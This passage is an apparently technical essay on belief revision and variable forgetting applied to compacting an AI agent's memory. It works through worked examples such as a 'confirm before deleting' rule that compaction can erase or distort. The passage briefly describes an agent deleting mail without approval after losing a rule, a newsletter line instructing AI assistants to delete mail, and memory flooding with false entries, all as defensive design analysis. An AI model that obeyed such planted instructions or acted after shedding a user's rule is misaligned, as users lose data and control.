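When the agent discovers the stranger, it drops only g. Both payments then no longer follow. The bank's message does not restore them, but evidence that the email was genuine does. This is close to what Glaister recommends, because the agent now gives up the belief it had reason to doubt. Recovery holds for g and does no harm here.

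The encoding takes more text than two bare facts, but one line about the source can serve many claims from the same message. The encoding assumes that the email is the agent's only evidence. If the bank had already confirmed invoice 101, that payment would need a second line, so that it remains when g is removed.

### Restoring from an archive

An agent can also recover a commitment by looking it up in the full conversation, which OpenClaw and Inspect keep on disk. Designers who reject the recovery postulate, as those of the agent memory system Kumiho do, can still give an agent a way to restore what it dropped.

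*Improving Recovery for Belief Bases*, by Johnson and Shapiro, formalizes this idea. Its system stores the current base, every sentence that has ever been in a base, and an order of preference among those sentences. An operation called reconsideration chooses the best consistent subset of all the stored sentences, where one belief outweighs any number of less preferred ones.

In one of Johnson and Shapiro's examples, relettered here to match the Cleopatra case, the base is {s, g, s→q}, where q is any consequence of her having had a son. Giving up s∨g leaves {s→q}. With ordinary base contraction, adding s∨g back gives {s∨g, s→q}, and s, g and q stay lost. With reconsideration, all three return. Johnson and Shapiro consider this correct because the agent once held s and g as beliefs in their own right and, in their view, the new information shows that the reason for removing them was mistaken.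 Hansson's reader would object that the book is still a novel, so it gives no reason to believe s or g.

In the invoice example, reconsideration would restore both payments as soon as it ran, even before the bank's message, unless something in the base contradicted them. Learning that a stranger sent the email doesn't contradict them, since a stranger's claim could still be true. An archive therefore needs to record why each sentence was removed, and the system has to check that reason before restoring anything.

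Restoring one belief can also disturb others. In another of Johnson and Shapiro's examples, when the agent accepts that a belief p is false, two older beliefs return, and one of them forces out a belief m that had no direct connection with p. Each removed belief is linked to the beliefs it conflicted with, so the program can find candidates for return by following those links instead of searching the entire archive. An agent that restores an old rule should likewise check it against what has happened since, because a user may have replaced it.

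| | Recovery by logic | Restoring from an archive |
|---|---|---|
| What stays in the context window | Conditionals that lead from p back to the lost beliefs | A short note saying what is in the archive |
| Space needed there | Up to about as much as the agent removed | One line, until the text comes back |
| What brings beliefs back | Accepting p again, for any reason | A program or agent deciding to fetch them |
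| What comes back | Every original belief | The chosen entries, in their original words |
| Main risk | Beliefs return although their source is still unreliable | Nobody fetches the entry, or it is out of date |

Logical recovery has the advantage of being automatic, at least for an ideal reasoner, but a language model might not apply a long conditional that it last used thousands of steps ago. An archive helps only if something prompts the agent to consult it, which is the purpose of the note left in the summary. For the suspended rule, the note could be "Confirmation before deleting: off for the current batch only; restore entry 2 when the batch ends". Ordinary software can then restore entry 2 when the batch finishes, so the model doesn't have to remember.

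It should restore only that entry, not the whole summary from before the batch. During the batch, the user may have said that Lena's mail concerns a court case, or withdrawn her approval for some other deletion. Loading the old summary would bring back the confirmation rule but erase any such update.

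## Removing a whole subject from memory

Users often want an agent to forget a whole subject, not just one statement. For example, someone back from a trip may say "forget about the Travel folder". Finding every sentence about the folder and contracting by each in turn would be tedious. An operation from logic called variable forgetting instead removes a piece of vocabulary and keeps every consequence of the memory that can be stated in the remaining vocabulary.

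### Boole's formula and Delgrande's definition

George Boole described the operation in 1854. To forget an atom p in a sentence φ, write φ once with p replaced by "true" (⊤) and once with p replaced by "false" (⊥), and join the two with "or":

forget(φ, p) = φ[p/⊤] ∨ φ[p/⊥]

Fangzhen Lin and Raymond Reiter introduced forgetting to AI in 1994 and extended it beyond simple atoms. According to Delgrande's *A Knowledge Level Account of Forgetting* (2017), they wanted an agent to drop earlier actions and states of the world without losing what it knew about the present and possible futures. Compaction has a similar purpose.

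Eiter and Kern-Isberner's *A Brief Survey on Forgetting from a Knowledge Representation and Reasoning Perspective* gives an example with three statements about a meal: the host will serve red or white wine, fish calls for white, and beef calls for red. Forgetting "fish" removes the statement about fish and leaves the other two unchanged.

Forgetting a word sometimes leaves a weaker form of the rule that used it. Suppose the agent deletes mail only if the user has confirmed (d→c), and the user confirms only by typing "yes" (c→y). If c is true, the two sentences reduce to y, and if c is false, they reduce to ¬d. Forgetting c therefore leaves y∨¬d, which is equivalent to d→y, meaning the agent deletes only if the user has typed "yes".

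Delgrande regards Boole's formula as one way to compute forgetting, and defines the operation itself more generally. Let Γ be the stored sentences, σ their vocabulary and ρ the part to forget. The result is

F(Γ, ρ) = Cn(Γ) ∩ L(σ∖ρ)

where L(σ∖ρ) contains every sentence that uses only the remaining vocabulary. So the agent works out everything that follows from its memory and keeps exactly the part it can state without the forgotten words.

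Delgrande's definition and Boole's formula can give different results for rules about what an agent knows. For example, an agent might have the instruction "once you know whether the user has confirmed, close the request". If a program replaces "the user has confirmed" with "true", the condition becomes "once you know whether true is true", which always holds. Replacing it with "false" has the same effect. Boole's formula therefore yields an unconditional "close the request", which did not follow from the original instruction. Eiter and Kern-Isberner describe a failure of the same kind. Delgrande's definition avoids it by keeping only sentences that already followed.

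Delgrande proves seven properties, which he considers the right ones for forgetting. Here ⊢ means "implies".

| In symbols | In words |
|---|---|
| Γ ⊢ F(Γ, ρ) | Forgetting creates no new conclusions |
| If Γ ⊢ Γ′, then F(Γ, ρ) ⊢ F(Γ′, ρ) | If one memory implies another, it still does after the same words go from both |
| F(Γ, ρ) = Cn(F(Γ, ρ)), within the remaining vocabulary | The result contains all its consequences that the remaining words can state |
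| If ρ′ ⊆ ρ, then F(Γ, ρ) = F(F(Γ, ρ′), ρ) | Forgetting some of the words beforehand makes no difference |
| F(Γ, ρ₁∪ρ₂) = F(Γ, ρ₁) ∩ F(Γ, ρ₂) | Forgetting two groups of words leaves what would survive the loss of either group alone |
| F(Γ, ρ₁∪ρ₂) = F(F(Γ, ρ₁), ρ₂) | The agent can forget the two groups one after the other |
| Cn(F(Γ, ρ)), taken in the full vocabulary, adds nothing to F(Γ, ρ) that the remaining words can state | Bringing the old words back into the language restores no information |

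Logically equivalent memories stay equivalent after an agent forgets the same subject from each, however they are worded. Contraction on a list of sentences doesn't guarantee this. The order in which an agent forgets several subjects also doesn't affect the result.

### Yue's rule without the word "confirmed"

An operation can have all seven properties and still erase a rule. Suppose the memory contains only d→c, and a compactor forgets c because the subject of confirmations seems finished. If c is true, the rule becomes d→⊤, which is always true. If c is false, it becomes d→⊥, which is equivalent to ¬d. Forgetting c leaves the disjunction of these two cases, ⊤ ∨ ¬d, which is always true, so nothing remains of the rule. If the agent later learns that the user has not confirmed, that fact no longer rules out d.

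If the memory also records that the user has not confirmed yet, it contains (d→c)∧¬c. This formula is false when c is true and reduces to ¬d when c is false, so removing c leaves ¬d, an unconditional ban on deleting. A later confirmation can't lift the ban because the memory no longer connects it to confirmation.

| Memory | After forgetting c | What goes wrong later |
|---|---|---|
| d→c | Nothing | The agent learns that the user hasn't confirmed, and may delete anyway |
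| d→c, ¬c | ¬d | The user confirms, and the agent still may not delete |
| d→c, c | Nothing | The user withdraws the confirmation, and the agent may go on deleting |

The rule is the same in every row. Forgetting either removes it or makes it stricter, depending on what the agent knew about confirmation when the compactor ran. The agent does not end up with a false belief in any row.

### When a commitment survives

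Delgrande's definition leads to an exact condition. A commitment φ survives the forgetting of some words exactly when the memory has a consequence ψ that doesn't use those words and implies φ. (If φ needs several such consequences, joining them with "and" gives a single one.)

A commitment φ that doesn't use the forgotten words easily meets the condition, because φ can serve as its own ψ. In *Propositional Independence*, Lang, Liberatore and Marquis (2003) prove that such a sentence follows from the memory after forgetting if and only if it followed before.

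If φ uses an atom x that is about to be forgotten, a program can check in advance whether φ will survive by testing whether the memory implies both φ[x/⊤] and φ[x/⊥]. This condition is necessary because any sentence without x that implies φ must imply it whether x is true or false. It is sufficient because the conjunction of the two versions is then a consequence of the memory that doesn't use x and implies φ.

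Setting c to true makes the rule d→c trivial, and setting c to false turns it into ¬d. So the rule survives the loss of "confirmed" only if the memory already implies that the agent does not delete. The rule survives in the second row of the table, since ¬d implies d→c, but only as part of a ban that is now too broad. The survival condition concerns whether a sentence still follows at the moment of forgetting. The future-behaviour test concerns what the agent may do after any later message, and the ban fails it because it still forbids deletion once the user confirms.

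### Which words to protect

A designer can use the survival condition in reverse, starting from the commitments and working out which words the compactor must never forget. A word can appear in a rule and still be safe to forget, so listing the words in each rule is not quite the right method. Suppose a user has said "in the test inbox, ask before deleting" and later "in the real inbox, ask before deleting". Each sentence names an inbox, but together they amount to "ask before deleting", so the agent can safely forget which inbox it is working in.

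Lang and colleagues define a sentence as independent of an atom if it is equivalent to some sentence that doesn't contain that atom. This holds exactly when replacing the atom with "true" and replacing it with "false" give equivalent sentences. In the rule d→c, replacing c with "true" gives ⊤ and replacing it with "false" gives ¬d. These are not equivalent, so the rule depends on c, and it also depends on d.

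The atoms on which at least one commitment depends form the core of a protected vocabulary. As long as the compactor forgets only other words, every commitment still follows. Unfortunately, this is not enough for the agent to apply them. Consider these two lines:

- q→¬s: if the file is confidential, the agent doesn't send it.
- n→q: if the file contains tax numbers, it is confidential.

The prohibition depends only on q and s, so a compactor might forget n. The second line then disappears, but the prohibition stays word for word. When the agent opens a file full of tax numbers, it has no reason to treat the file as confidential. A retention check like that of Wang and colleagues would find the rule intact.

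Forgetting q instead leaves n→¬s, so the agent doesn't send files that contain tax numbers. This is what the user wanted, but the agent no longer has a rule about confidential files, which matters if she describes some other file as confidential.

The protected vocabulary therefore has to include the words for the agent's own actions and the words in which evidence, permissions and instructions may arrive later. If it does, a result of Lang and colleagues gives a strong guarantee. When a new piece of information α doesn't depend on the forgotten words V,

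forget(Γ∧α, V) is equivalent to forget(Γ, V)∧α.

Forgetting V and then learning α has the same effect as learning α and then forgetting V. So whatever an agent later learns in the remaining vocabulary, it will draw the same conclusions in that vocabulary from the reduced memory as from the full one. To that extent, variable forgetting meets the future-behaviour test.

The guarantee covers adding information but not withdrawing it. Suppose the compactor has forgotten q, and the company then announces that files with tax numbers are no longer confidential. The agent has n→¬s, which doesn't mention confidentiality, so it can't tell that the announcement removes the rule's basis. The compactor must therefore keep a user's original wording of a rule for as long as anyone might amend it, even if a shorter rule would currently have the same effect.

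Lang and colleagues also describe a finer operation, literal forgetting, which drops information in only one direction. In their example, it is fine to forget that someone is alive but a mistake to forget that someone is dead, because death is permanent. Similarly, an agent could forget that a message is still in the inbox but remember that it has permanently deleted another. Literal forgetting still doesn't preserve Yue's rule, because if the agent forgets only the negative fact ¬c from (d→c)∧¬c, the result is still ¬d.

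All this assumes a fixed list of atoms, which English doesn't have. A summariser may write "authorised contacts" where the user wrote "the approved list", and the agent may not recognise that they mean the same thing. To protect a word, a designer has to make the summariser use the user's term, or store the term with its definition.

### Forgetting can make a memory longer

One might expect a memory with fewer words in its vocabulary to take up less space. It may take up more. Suppose an agent has ten rules for work outside office hours and ten others for work during them. Let x mean "it is office hours". The rules are then

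- a₁∨x, a₂∨x, …, a₁₀∨x
- b₁∨¬x, b₂∨¬x, …, b₁₀∨¬x

where each a is a precaution for evenings and weekends, and each b is a precaution for the working day.

These are clauses, meaning atoms or their negations joined by "or". To forget x from a list of clauses, Delgrande keeps every clause that doesn't mention x. He then pairs each clause containing x with each clause containing ¬x, drops x and ¬x, and joins what is left of the two with "or". Here a₁∨x and b₁∨¬x give a₁∨b₁. The ten clauses with x and the ten with ¬x form 100 pairs, so 100 clauses replace the original 20, and none is redundant.

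Boole's formula gives an equivalent result that is much shorter:

(b₁∧…∧b₁₀) ∨ (a₁∧…∧a₁₀)

But this single entry combines twenty rules, which causes the problems described in the section on contraction. If the user changes one rule, the agent has to rewrite the whole entry. Both versions also fail to preserve the purpose of the rules, because an agent can satisfy them by taking the weekend precautions on a Tuesday.

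If x appears in m clauses and ¬x in n others, forgetting x replaces those m+n clauses with at most m×n. The list gets shorter if m or n is 0 or 1. The best case is a finished subject with no links to anything else, because the method drops its clauses and leaves the rest unchanged. A word that connects many rules is the worst case, and the agent is also likely to need it.

Boole's formula can double the length of the memory each time an agent forgets an atom, so forgetting 20 atoms could multiply the length by about a million. Simplifying after each step helps, but Eiter and Kern-Isberner explain why no fast method of simplifying can always prevent exponential growth unless P = NP (meaning that every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly is also one it can solve quickly). Once the agent has forgotten every atom, only "true" or "false" remains, which shows whether the original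 sentences could all be true together. Determining this is a standard hard problem in computer science.

More computing time would not remove the difficulty. Lang and colleagues show that for some memories, even the shortest possible result of forgetting is probably too long to write down. The length of the result can grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the original, unless an unlikely relationship between complexity classes holds. They also classify two tasks that a designer might want to automate:

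- Deciding whether a sentence depends on a given atom is NP-complete, which makes it about as hard as the standard problem above.
- Deciding whether two memories have the same consequences in a chosen vocabulary is Π₂ᵖ-complete, which most researchers believe to be harder still. This is the check someone would run to confirm that a summary preserves everything statable in the protected vocabulary.

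These results concern the worst case. If every clause has at most two parts, as d→c does when written ¬d∨c, a program can test dependence quickly. A user's side constraints are usually few and short, so running time should rarely matter for them. It would matter if someone tried to translate a whole history of 100,000 tokens into logic and then forget most of its vocabulary.

### How forgetting differs from contraction

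Contraction makes an agent stop believing a statement, while forgetting removes the terms needed to express it. In the wine example, contracting by "there will be fish" changes nothing because the host never believed it, but forgetting "fish" removes the line that pairs fish with white wine.

Forgetting a subject can also preserve a belief that contraction would remove. If the host also believes "if there is no fish, serve white", then white wine follows whether or not there is fish. Forgetting "fish" therefore leaves "serve white" in place, as Eiter and Kern-Isberner point out. But to contract by "if there is fish, serve white", the host has to stop believing "serve white", because that belief implies the line about fish.

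Forgetting has a single correct result, whereas contraction usually requires choosing which of several beliefs to give up. Forgetting is therefore easier to specify, but its result doesn't depend on which beliefs are worth keeping. Contraction works better for Yue's rule, d→c. Suppose the compactor has to discard whatever the agent currently believes about confirmation, because that information will soon be out of date. Contracting the list {d→c, ¬c} by ¬c leaves the rule, and so does contracting {d→c, c} by c. In the third case, the memory contains only the rule, so there is no belief about confirmation to give up and the rule stays. Forgetting c destroyed or distorted the rule in all three cases.

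Forgetting an atom p and contracting by p partly coincide. When an agent believes p, forgetting p removes that belief and adds only possibilities in which p is false. Adding p back therefore restores the original belief set, as the recovery postulate requires. But if the agent has no opinion about p, contraction by p changes nothing, while forgetting p can still remove a rule that mentions p.

### Forgetting words from ranked beliefs

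So far the agent has either had a belief or lacked it, but an agent may also regard some possibilities as more plausible than others. One way to represent this is to rank each assignment of true and false, with 0 for the most plausible. The agent believes whatever is true in every assignment of rank 0.

Becker, Kern-Isberner and colleagues (2021), in *Forgetting Formulas and Signature Elements in Epistemic States*, study how to remove words from such a ranking. They use marginalisation, an idea familiar from probability theory. When c goes, each remaining possibility takes the lowest rank among the assignments that it now covers. For example, suppose an agent ranks deletion and confirmation like this:

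| | The user has confirmed | The user has not confirmed | After marginalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| The agent doesn't delete | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At first the agent believes that the user has not confirmed and that it doesn't delete. Deleting without confirmation is very implausible, at rank 3, but if the user confirms, deleting becomes as plausible as not deleting. After marginalisation the agent still believes that it doesn't delete. This ban now applies whether or not the user confirms, but it is less firm because the rank of 3 is gone.

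Becker and colleagues prove that marginalisation always leaves the same beliefs as Delgrande's forgetting. They adapt his properties to ranked states and show that any other operation with those properties, if it produces a ranking over the reduced vocabulary, keeps the same beliefs or fewer. So once "confirmed" has gone, neither a ranking nor another operation with the same properties can preserve Yue's rule.

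### Why the properties fail for sentences

Delgrande's properties suit the forgetting of words. Becker and colleagues translated them to the forgetting of sentences and proved that only one operation satisfies the translated properties. That operation leaves an agent believing only logical truths, whatever sentence it set out to forget.

The proof is short and relies mainly on three of the translated properties:

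- Inclusion of parts: if φ implies ψ, then forgetting ψ and afterwards φ gives the same result as forgetting φ alone.
- Forgetting in sequence: forgetting φ∨ψ gives the same result as forgetting φ and afterwards ψ.
- Success: after the agent forgets φ, φ no longer follows, unless it is a logical truth.

Let φ be "the lease ends on 30 June" and ψ be the rule about confirmation. Since φ∧ψ implies φ, forgetting φ and then φ∧ψ is the same as forgetting φ∧ψ, by inclusion of parts. By forgetting in sequence, it is also the same as forgetting φ∨(φ∧ψ), which is logically equivalent to φ. Forgetting φ∧ψ therefore has the same result as forgetting φ and, by the same argument, as forgetting ψ. So forgetting the lease date has the same effect as forgetting the rule, and the same holds for any other pair of sentences. By success, then, only logical truths can remain.

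The theorem is correct, but it depends on a questionable translation. Adding part of a set of words to the whole set leaves the set unchanged. Becker and colleagues translate "ψ is part of φ" as "φ implies ψ", and "φ together with ψ" as φ∨ψ. But when φ implies ψ, φ∨ψ is equivalent to ψ, so adding the part to the whole leaves only the part. Using φ∧ψ instead would fix this.

They considered "and" but rejected it because an agent can usually give up "φ and ψ" by giving up only one of them. This objection is weaker than it seems, because one of Delgrande's other properties, translated with "and", requires that forgetting φ∧ψ leave only what survives forgetting φ and also survives forgetting ψ. By success, neither φ nor ψ could then remain.

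With "and" in place of "or", the properties no longer force the agent to forget everything. An agent can satisfy all of them by adding every assignment in which φ is false to the possibilities it considers. When the agent believes φ, this operation is full meet contraction, which satisfies only a conditional version of the plain rule about confirmation. A designer is unlikely to want this operation, but it shows that the agent is forced to forget everything because of the choice of "or".

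There are less destructive ways to forget a sentence, outside Delgrande's list of properties. Partial meet contraction can remove the date of the lease and keep the rule. Fernández–Duque and colleagues break a sentence into clauses and add situations in which one clause is false. If the sentence is "ask before deleting, and ask before archiving", they can make either half false, so there is no single correct result. Their logic counts something as true after forgetting only if it holds for every such choice. They also distinguish forgetting a sentence from forgetting whether it is true. After forgetting whether it is true, the agent must consider it possible that the sentence is true and possible that it is false, whichever it believed before.

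### What "forget about it" can mean

Delgrande concludes that contraction is not a kind of forgetting, because he takes forgetting to be an operation on a language and contraction to concern beliefs about the world. In 2019, Christoph Beierle and colleagues took a wider view, closer to the everyday sense of the word. They described several kinds of forgetting, including contraction and marginalisation, within one framework of ranked states. They call marginalisation "focusing", and it may be temporary, as when someone sets irrelevant matters aside to think about the relevant ones. Becker and colleagues side with Beierle's group. They accept that contraction differs from removing words, but think Delgrande's account is too narrow to cover forgetting in general.

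The wider view is more useful to someone building an agent, because users say "forget" for all of these. A user who says "Forget what I said about the lease" probably wants contraction. One who says "Forget about the lease for now" wants the agent to focus on something else and keep the information. A request to erase personal data is closer to Delgrande's operation. Becker and colleagues mention the European right to be forgotten and note that deleting some data is not enough if a system can still infer the same information from the rest.

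A program that picks the wrong operation can damage rules that seem unrelated. Suppose the user has said that every folder is off limits without her confirmation, and later says "forget about the Travel folder". Lin and Reiter defined how to forget a single fact, such as "the Travel folder is off limits". Applied here, their operation turns the general rule into "every folder other than Travel is off limits without confirmation", which removes the folder's protection when the user wanted the agent to stop thinking about it. In Eiter and Kern-Isberner's version of the example, "everyone is a student" becomes "everyone other than John is a student".

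To forget an individual, Delgrande instead replaces the name with "someone" wherever it appears. Forgetting the Travel folder would leave the general rule about folders intact, because that rule doesn't name it. But forgetting Marco would turn "don't send the payroll file to Marco" into "there is someone to whom the agent must not send the payroll file", which is true but useless. A rule that refers to the approved list would survive erasing Marco's name, which is another reason to store the rule behind a refusal as well as the verdict.

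It also matters whether the agent can tell that it has forgotten something. Eiter and Kern-Isberner report that Hans van Ditmarsch and colleagues distinguished in 2009 between becoming ignorant and becoming unaware. An ignorant agent knows that it doesn't know whether the user has confirmed, so it can ask her or search the archive. An unaware agent has lost the concept of confirmation, so it can't ask about it. Delgrande's operation makes the agent unaware. A compactor that has to drop the details of a subject can leave a line such as "confirmation status removed; check with the user before deleting", which keeps the word "confirmation" in the agent's vocabulary.

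## Ranking commitments by how firmly they are held

Unlike forgetting a word, giving up a belief usually involves a choice, which the basic postulates leave open. In 1988 Gärdenfors and Makinson proposed settling such choices with epistemic entrenchment, a ranking of beliefs by how reluctantly the agent would give them up. Gärdenfors had science in mind. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, people should generally give up a single factual statement before a law of nature, because the law explains more.

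### Five conditions on a ranking

The notation p ≤ q means that the agent holds p at most as firmly as q, and p < q means that it holds p less firmly than q. Gärdenfors set five conditions on this ordering.

| Condition | In symbols | With an agent's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | If p ≤ q and q ≤ s, then p ≤ s | If a task note is no firmer than a preference, and the preference is no firmer than the approval rule, the note is no firmer than the rule |
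| Dominance | If p implies q, then p ≤ q | "Every deletion needs approval" is no firmer than "deleting Lena's mail needs approval" |
| Conjunctiveness | p ≤ p∧q or q ≤ p∧q | "This is the test inbox and deletions need approval" is at least as firm as one of its halves |
| Minimality | If K is consistent, p ∉ K exactly when p ≤ q for every q | Statements the agent doesn't believe, such as "the user has approved everything", are at the bottom, and its beliefs are above them |
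| Maximality | If q ≤ p for every q, then p is a logical truth | No rule is at the very top, so the agent can give up any rule |

The first three conditions imply that the agent can compare any two sentences. By conjunctiveness, either p or q is at most as firm as p∧q. If p is, then dominance gives p∧q ≤ q, because p∧q implies q, and transitivity gives p ≤ q. If q is, the same steps give q ≤ p.

Dominance and conjunctiveness together imply that a conjunction is exactly as firm as its weaker part. Dominance prevents it from being firmer than either part, and conjunctiveness prevents it from being weaker than both. A note that joins the approval rule to a guess about the inbox is therefore only as firm as the guess, so merging the two can cause the agent to lose the rule.

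Dominance makes an instance of a rule at least as firm as the rule itself. If the user says "you needn't ask about promotions", the agent has to give up "every deletion needs approval", but it can keep "deleting Lena's mail needs approval". It could not give up the sentence about Lena and keep the general rule. A summariser selecting the most important points may well keep the broad rule and cut the instance as a detail. Lena's mail then stays protected only until the user relaxes the broad rule.

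Maximality is the condition that a designer is most likely to reject, because it rules out commitments that nothing can remove.

### The contraction rule

Given such a ranking, an agent that gives up p keeps another belief q exactly when

p < p∨q

If p is a logical truth, the agent can't give it up and keeps everything. For example, let t mean "this is the test inbox" and r mean "the rule that deletions need approval is in force", which stays true even if an agent breaks the rule. The agent keeps r after giving up t if it holds t∨r more firmly than t. The sentence t∨r is false only if this is the real inbox and deletions there need no approval. So the agent keeps r if it considers that combination less plausible than simply being in the real inbox.

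The calculation is easier with ranked assignments, where 0 is again the most plausible. The firmness of a belief is the rank of the most plausible assignment in which it is false. To give up t, the agent adds the most plausible assignments in which t is false to those it already considers possible. Here are two rankings of the same four assignments:

| | Standing rule | Test-only rule |
|---|---|---|
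| Test inbox, approval needed | 0 | 0 |
| Real inbox, approval needed | 1 | 2 |
| Real inbox, no approval needed | 3 | 1 |
| Test inbox, no approval needed | 4 | 4 |
| Firmness of t | 1 | 1 |
| Firmness of r | 3 | 1 |
| Firmness of t∨r | 3 | 1 |
| After giving up t | Keeps r | Loses r |

Under the standing-rule ranking, the agent adds "real inbox, approval needed" and still believes that deletions need approval. Under the test-only ranking, it adds "real inbox, no approval needed". It held the rule only as a feature of the test inbox, so once it is unsure that the inbox is a test, it is also unsure that deletions need approval. If it then learns for certain that the inbox is real, it concludes that it may delete without asking.

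Both agents start with the same beliefs, t and r. The summary "This is the test inbox. Deletions need approval." describes either of them accurately but doesn't show which one will start deleting. A user who typed the rule during weeks of trials on a toy inbox may never have made clear whether it applied beyond testing. The summary needs a few more words, such as "in every inbox" or "during testing".

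Severe withdrawal uses a simpler rule than the standard one: the agent keeps r if r itself is firmer than t. This is why the method links unrelated beliefs. Suppose t and r are independent and equally firm, with rank 1 for each assignment in which exactly one of them is false and rank 2 for the assignment in which both are. Under the simpler rule, the agent drops r along with t. Under the standard rule, it keeps r because t∨r has firmness 2. A compactor that discards everything below an importance threshold makes the same mistake as the simpler rule.

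According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contraction by entrenchment and contraction by ranked possibilities each produce exactly the partial meet contractions that satisfy all eight postulates. The postulates therefore allow both rankings in the table, including the one that loses the rule.

### Where a ranking could come from

The theory does not specify the ranking, so a designer has to choose one and can base it on any of at least five sources. Suppose the user typed "ask before deleting" in her first message, and hundreds of steps later the agent wrote itself the note "Next: clear the remaining promotional mail."

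| Source of the ranking | Which comes out firmer | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Recency | The note | It is newer |
| Number of dependents | The note | Plans and progress reports build on it, and little builds on a prohibition |
| Confidence | Neither | The agent is sure that both are in the history |
| Issuer's authority | The rule | The user outranks the agent |
| Harm if lost | The rule | Without the rule the agent deletes mail; without the note it has to plan again |

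Trusting the most recent statement works reasonably well for facts. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) found that this rule did no harm on a sample of ordinary conversations, which rarely contain contradictions. On a test full of contradictory and outdated statements, the rule scored 67, while a method that weighed each statement by its reliability scored 100.

Some systems also let old entries fade. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) describes one, MemoryBank, whose entries decay over time unless something reinforces them. In Singh's system, the probability of a belief drifts back towards an even split among the alternatives:

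pₜ = λᵗ p₀ + (1 − λᵗ)/n

where p₀ is the initial probability, t here is the time since the last update, λ is a retention factor below 1 and n is the number of alternatives. Singh designed this for facts about people. Applied to a rule that is either in force or lifted, with λ at 0.99 per step, it would take an agent from certainty to 68 per cent after 100 steps and 52 per cent after 300. A person's employer may well have changed since anyone last mentioned it, but a user's silence doesn't lift her rule.

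Counting dependents is closer to what Gärdenfors intended, since a law of nature supports many other beliefs. It works badly for prohibitions, because an agent draws few conclusions from a prohibition until it is about to break it. Kumiho, the memory system described in *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (Park 2026), records which beliefs depend on which, so a program could count each belief's dependents. Kumiho uses these links to find conclusions that may need rechecking. Its contraction operation does not rank beliefs. It removes every current entry that explicitly contains the unwanted statement, but if two entries imply the statement only together, it removes neither.

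A designer could instead count the stored lines that imply each belief. Rott points out in *Just Because* that this breaks conjunctiveness. If t and r are stored as separate lines, each scores 1, but t∧r scores 0 because no single line implies it.

Confidence has the same defect if it means probability, because ten independent notes that are each 95 per cent likely to be true have only a 60 per cent chance of all being true. Under entrenchment, their conjunction is as firm as the weakest note. Confidence estimated from wording is also easy to exploit. In Singh's tests, a confidently worded false entry received a reliability score of 0.96. Singh therefore limits the trust in an entry to the trust in its source, however the entry is worded. In the tests, flooding the memory with false entries never succeeded against this limit but succeeded every time against the simpler methods.

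The limit works only if the system knows where each claim came from. If an agent copies a stranger's claim into its own notes, the claim appears to come from the agent. Singh describes how to track claims through such steps but did not implement this. Compaction routinely causes this misattribution because the summariser rewrites everyone's statements as its own.

Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, combine authority with harm. Their classifier estimates the probability that a line is a constraint, and they multiply it by a weight for the source:

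- system: 1.5
- developer: 1.25
- user: 1.0
- tool: 0.75
- retrieved text: 0.6

An instruction in a newsletter telling AI assistants to delete old mail might look 95 per cent likely to be a constraint, but it would score only 0.57 because the scheme gives less weight to sources with less authority. A user's rule at 90 per cent would score 0.9. The scheme has no weight for notes the agent writes itself, and authority can't be used to rank one instruction above another from the same user.

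To find constraints, Zerhoudi and colleagues ask how much more dangerous the agent's worst action would become without the line:

margin(i) = maxₐ [P(unsafe | a, K without i) − P(unsafe | a, K)]

A language model estimates a score for each line, and lines that score above 0.5 count as constraints. The method can catch rules that are worded as facts. For example, removing "The patient is allergic to penicillin" could lead a medical agent to prescribe amoxicillin.

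Of the five sources, harm comes closest to what a designer wants to protect, but this formula violates dominance. If the notes contain both "every deletion needs approval" and "deleting Lena's mail needs approval", removing the second makes no action more dangerous, because the first still covers Lena's mail. The second therefore scores 0 and ranks below the first. Two copies of the same rule would both score 0, so a compactor that relied on the scores could drop both.

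### Putting numbers on stored lines

Nobody can rank every sentence by hand, so a designer will usually assign numbers to the stored lines and calculate the rest. A popular method makes a derived belief as firm as the weakest line in its strongest proof. Suppose the notes are:

- level 3: deletions need approval
- level 2: this is the test inbox
- level 1: the user likes short reports

When the agent gives up "this is the test inbox", the contraction rule lets it keep "the user likes short reports" only if "this is the test inbox or the user likes short reports" is firmer than the inbox line. It isn't, because its strongest proof uses the inbox line alone, at level 2. So the agent forgets that the user likes short reports. If the user instead lifts the approval rule, the agent loses all three lines. Rott calls this the drowning effect. His remedy is to compare what the agent could keep after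 giving up each belief, instead of the proofs, but this leaves some pairs of beliefs unranked.

Adding up penalties also avoids drowning, at least for unrelated lines, and still gives every belief a number. Each line has a penalty for dropping it, based for instance on harm. The firmness of a sentence is the smallest total penalty for dropping enough lines that the sentence no longer follows from the rest. To stop believing "test inbox or short reports", the agent has to drop both lines, for a total penalty of 2+1 = 3. This is more than the penalty of 2 for dropping the inbox line alone, so the agent keeps the preference.

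This ranking meets all five conditions as long as every penalty is positive. The agent stops believing p∧q as soon as it stops believing p or q, so the total penalty for giving up p∧q is the smaller of the totals for p and q. If p implies q, any way of giving up q also gives up p, so the total for p can't be higher than the total for q. The total is zero for statements the agent doesn't believe, and the agent can't give up a logical truth no matter which lines it drops. The sentence about Lena's mail now ranks as firmer than the general rule, because the agent would have to drop both lines to stop believing that sentence.

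Penalties also show how the two inbox rankings could arise from what the agent wrote down:

| Standing rule | Penalty | Test-only rule | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| This is the test inbox | 1 | This is the test inbox | 1 |
| Deletions need approval | 2 | In the test inbox, deletions need approval | 4 |
| In the test inbox, deletions need approval | 2 | In the real inbox, they don't | 1 |

The rank of an assignment is the total penalty of the lines it makes false. Ranks computed this way match every number in the earlier table. The rule survives on the left because it has its own line.

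Adding up penalties also has a drawback. If the penalty is 1 for dropping a task note and 10 for dropping the approval rule, the agent will drop the rule when keeping it would mean dropping eleven notes. A designer can prevent this by making the penalty for dropping the rule larger than the total for all the notes.

### Ranking by type of belief

A designer might prefer to rank whole categories. Zerhoudi and colleagues sort an agent's knowledge into constraints, procedures, factual beliefs, preferences and past events. Their compactor keeps constraints and procedures in full, compresses beliefs and preferences, and reduces events to placeholders. On five public text collections, it preserved two to four times as many safety rules as the best compactor that called a language model only once.

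Categories help decide how closely a summary must follow the original wording, but they are a poor way to choose between conflicting commitments. In the payroll case, "don't send Marco the file" is a constraint and "Marco is not on the list" is a belief. An agent that ranks constraints above beliefs will therefore still refuse to send Marco the file after he joins the list, even though the reason for refusing is gone. No entrenchment condition forbids this, since dominance allows a conclusion to be held more firmly than its premises.

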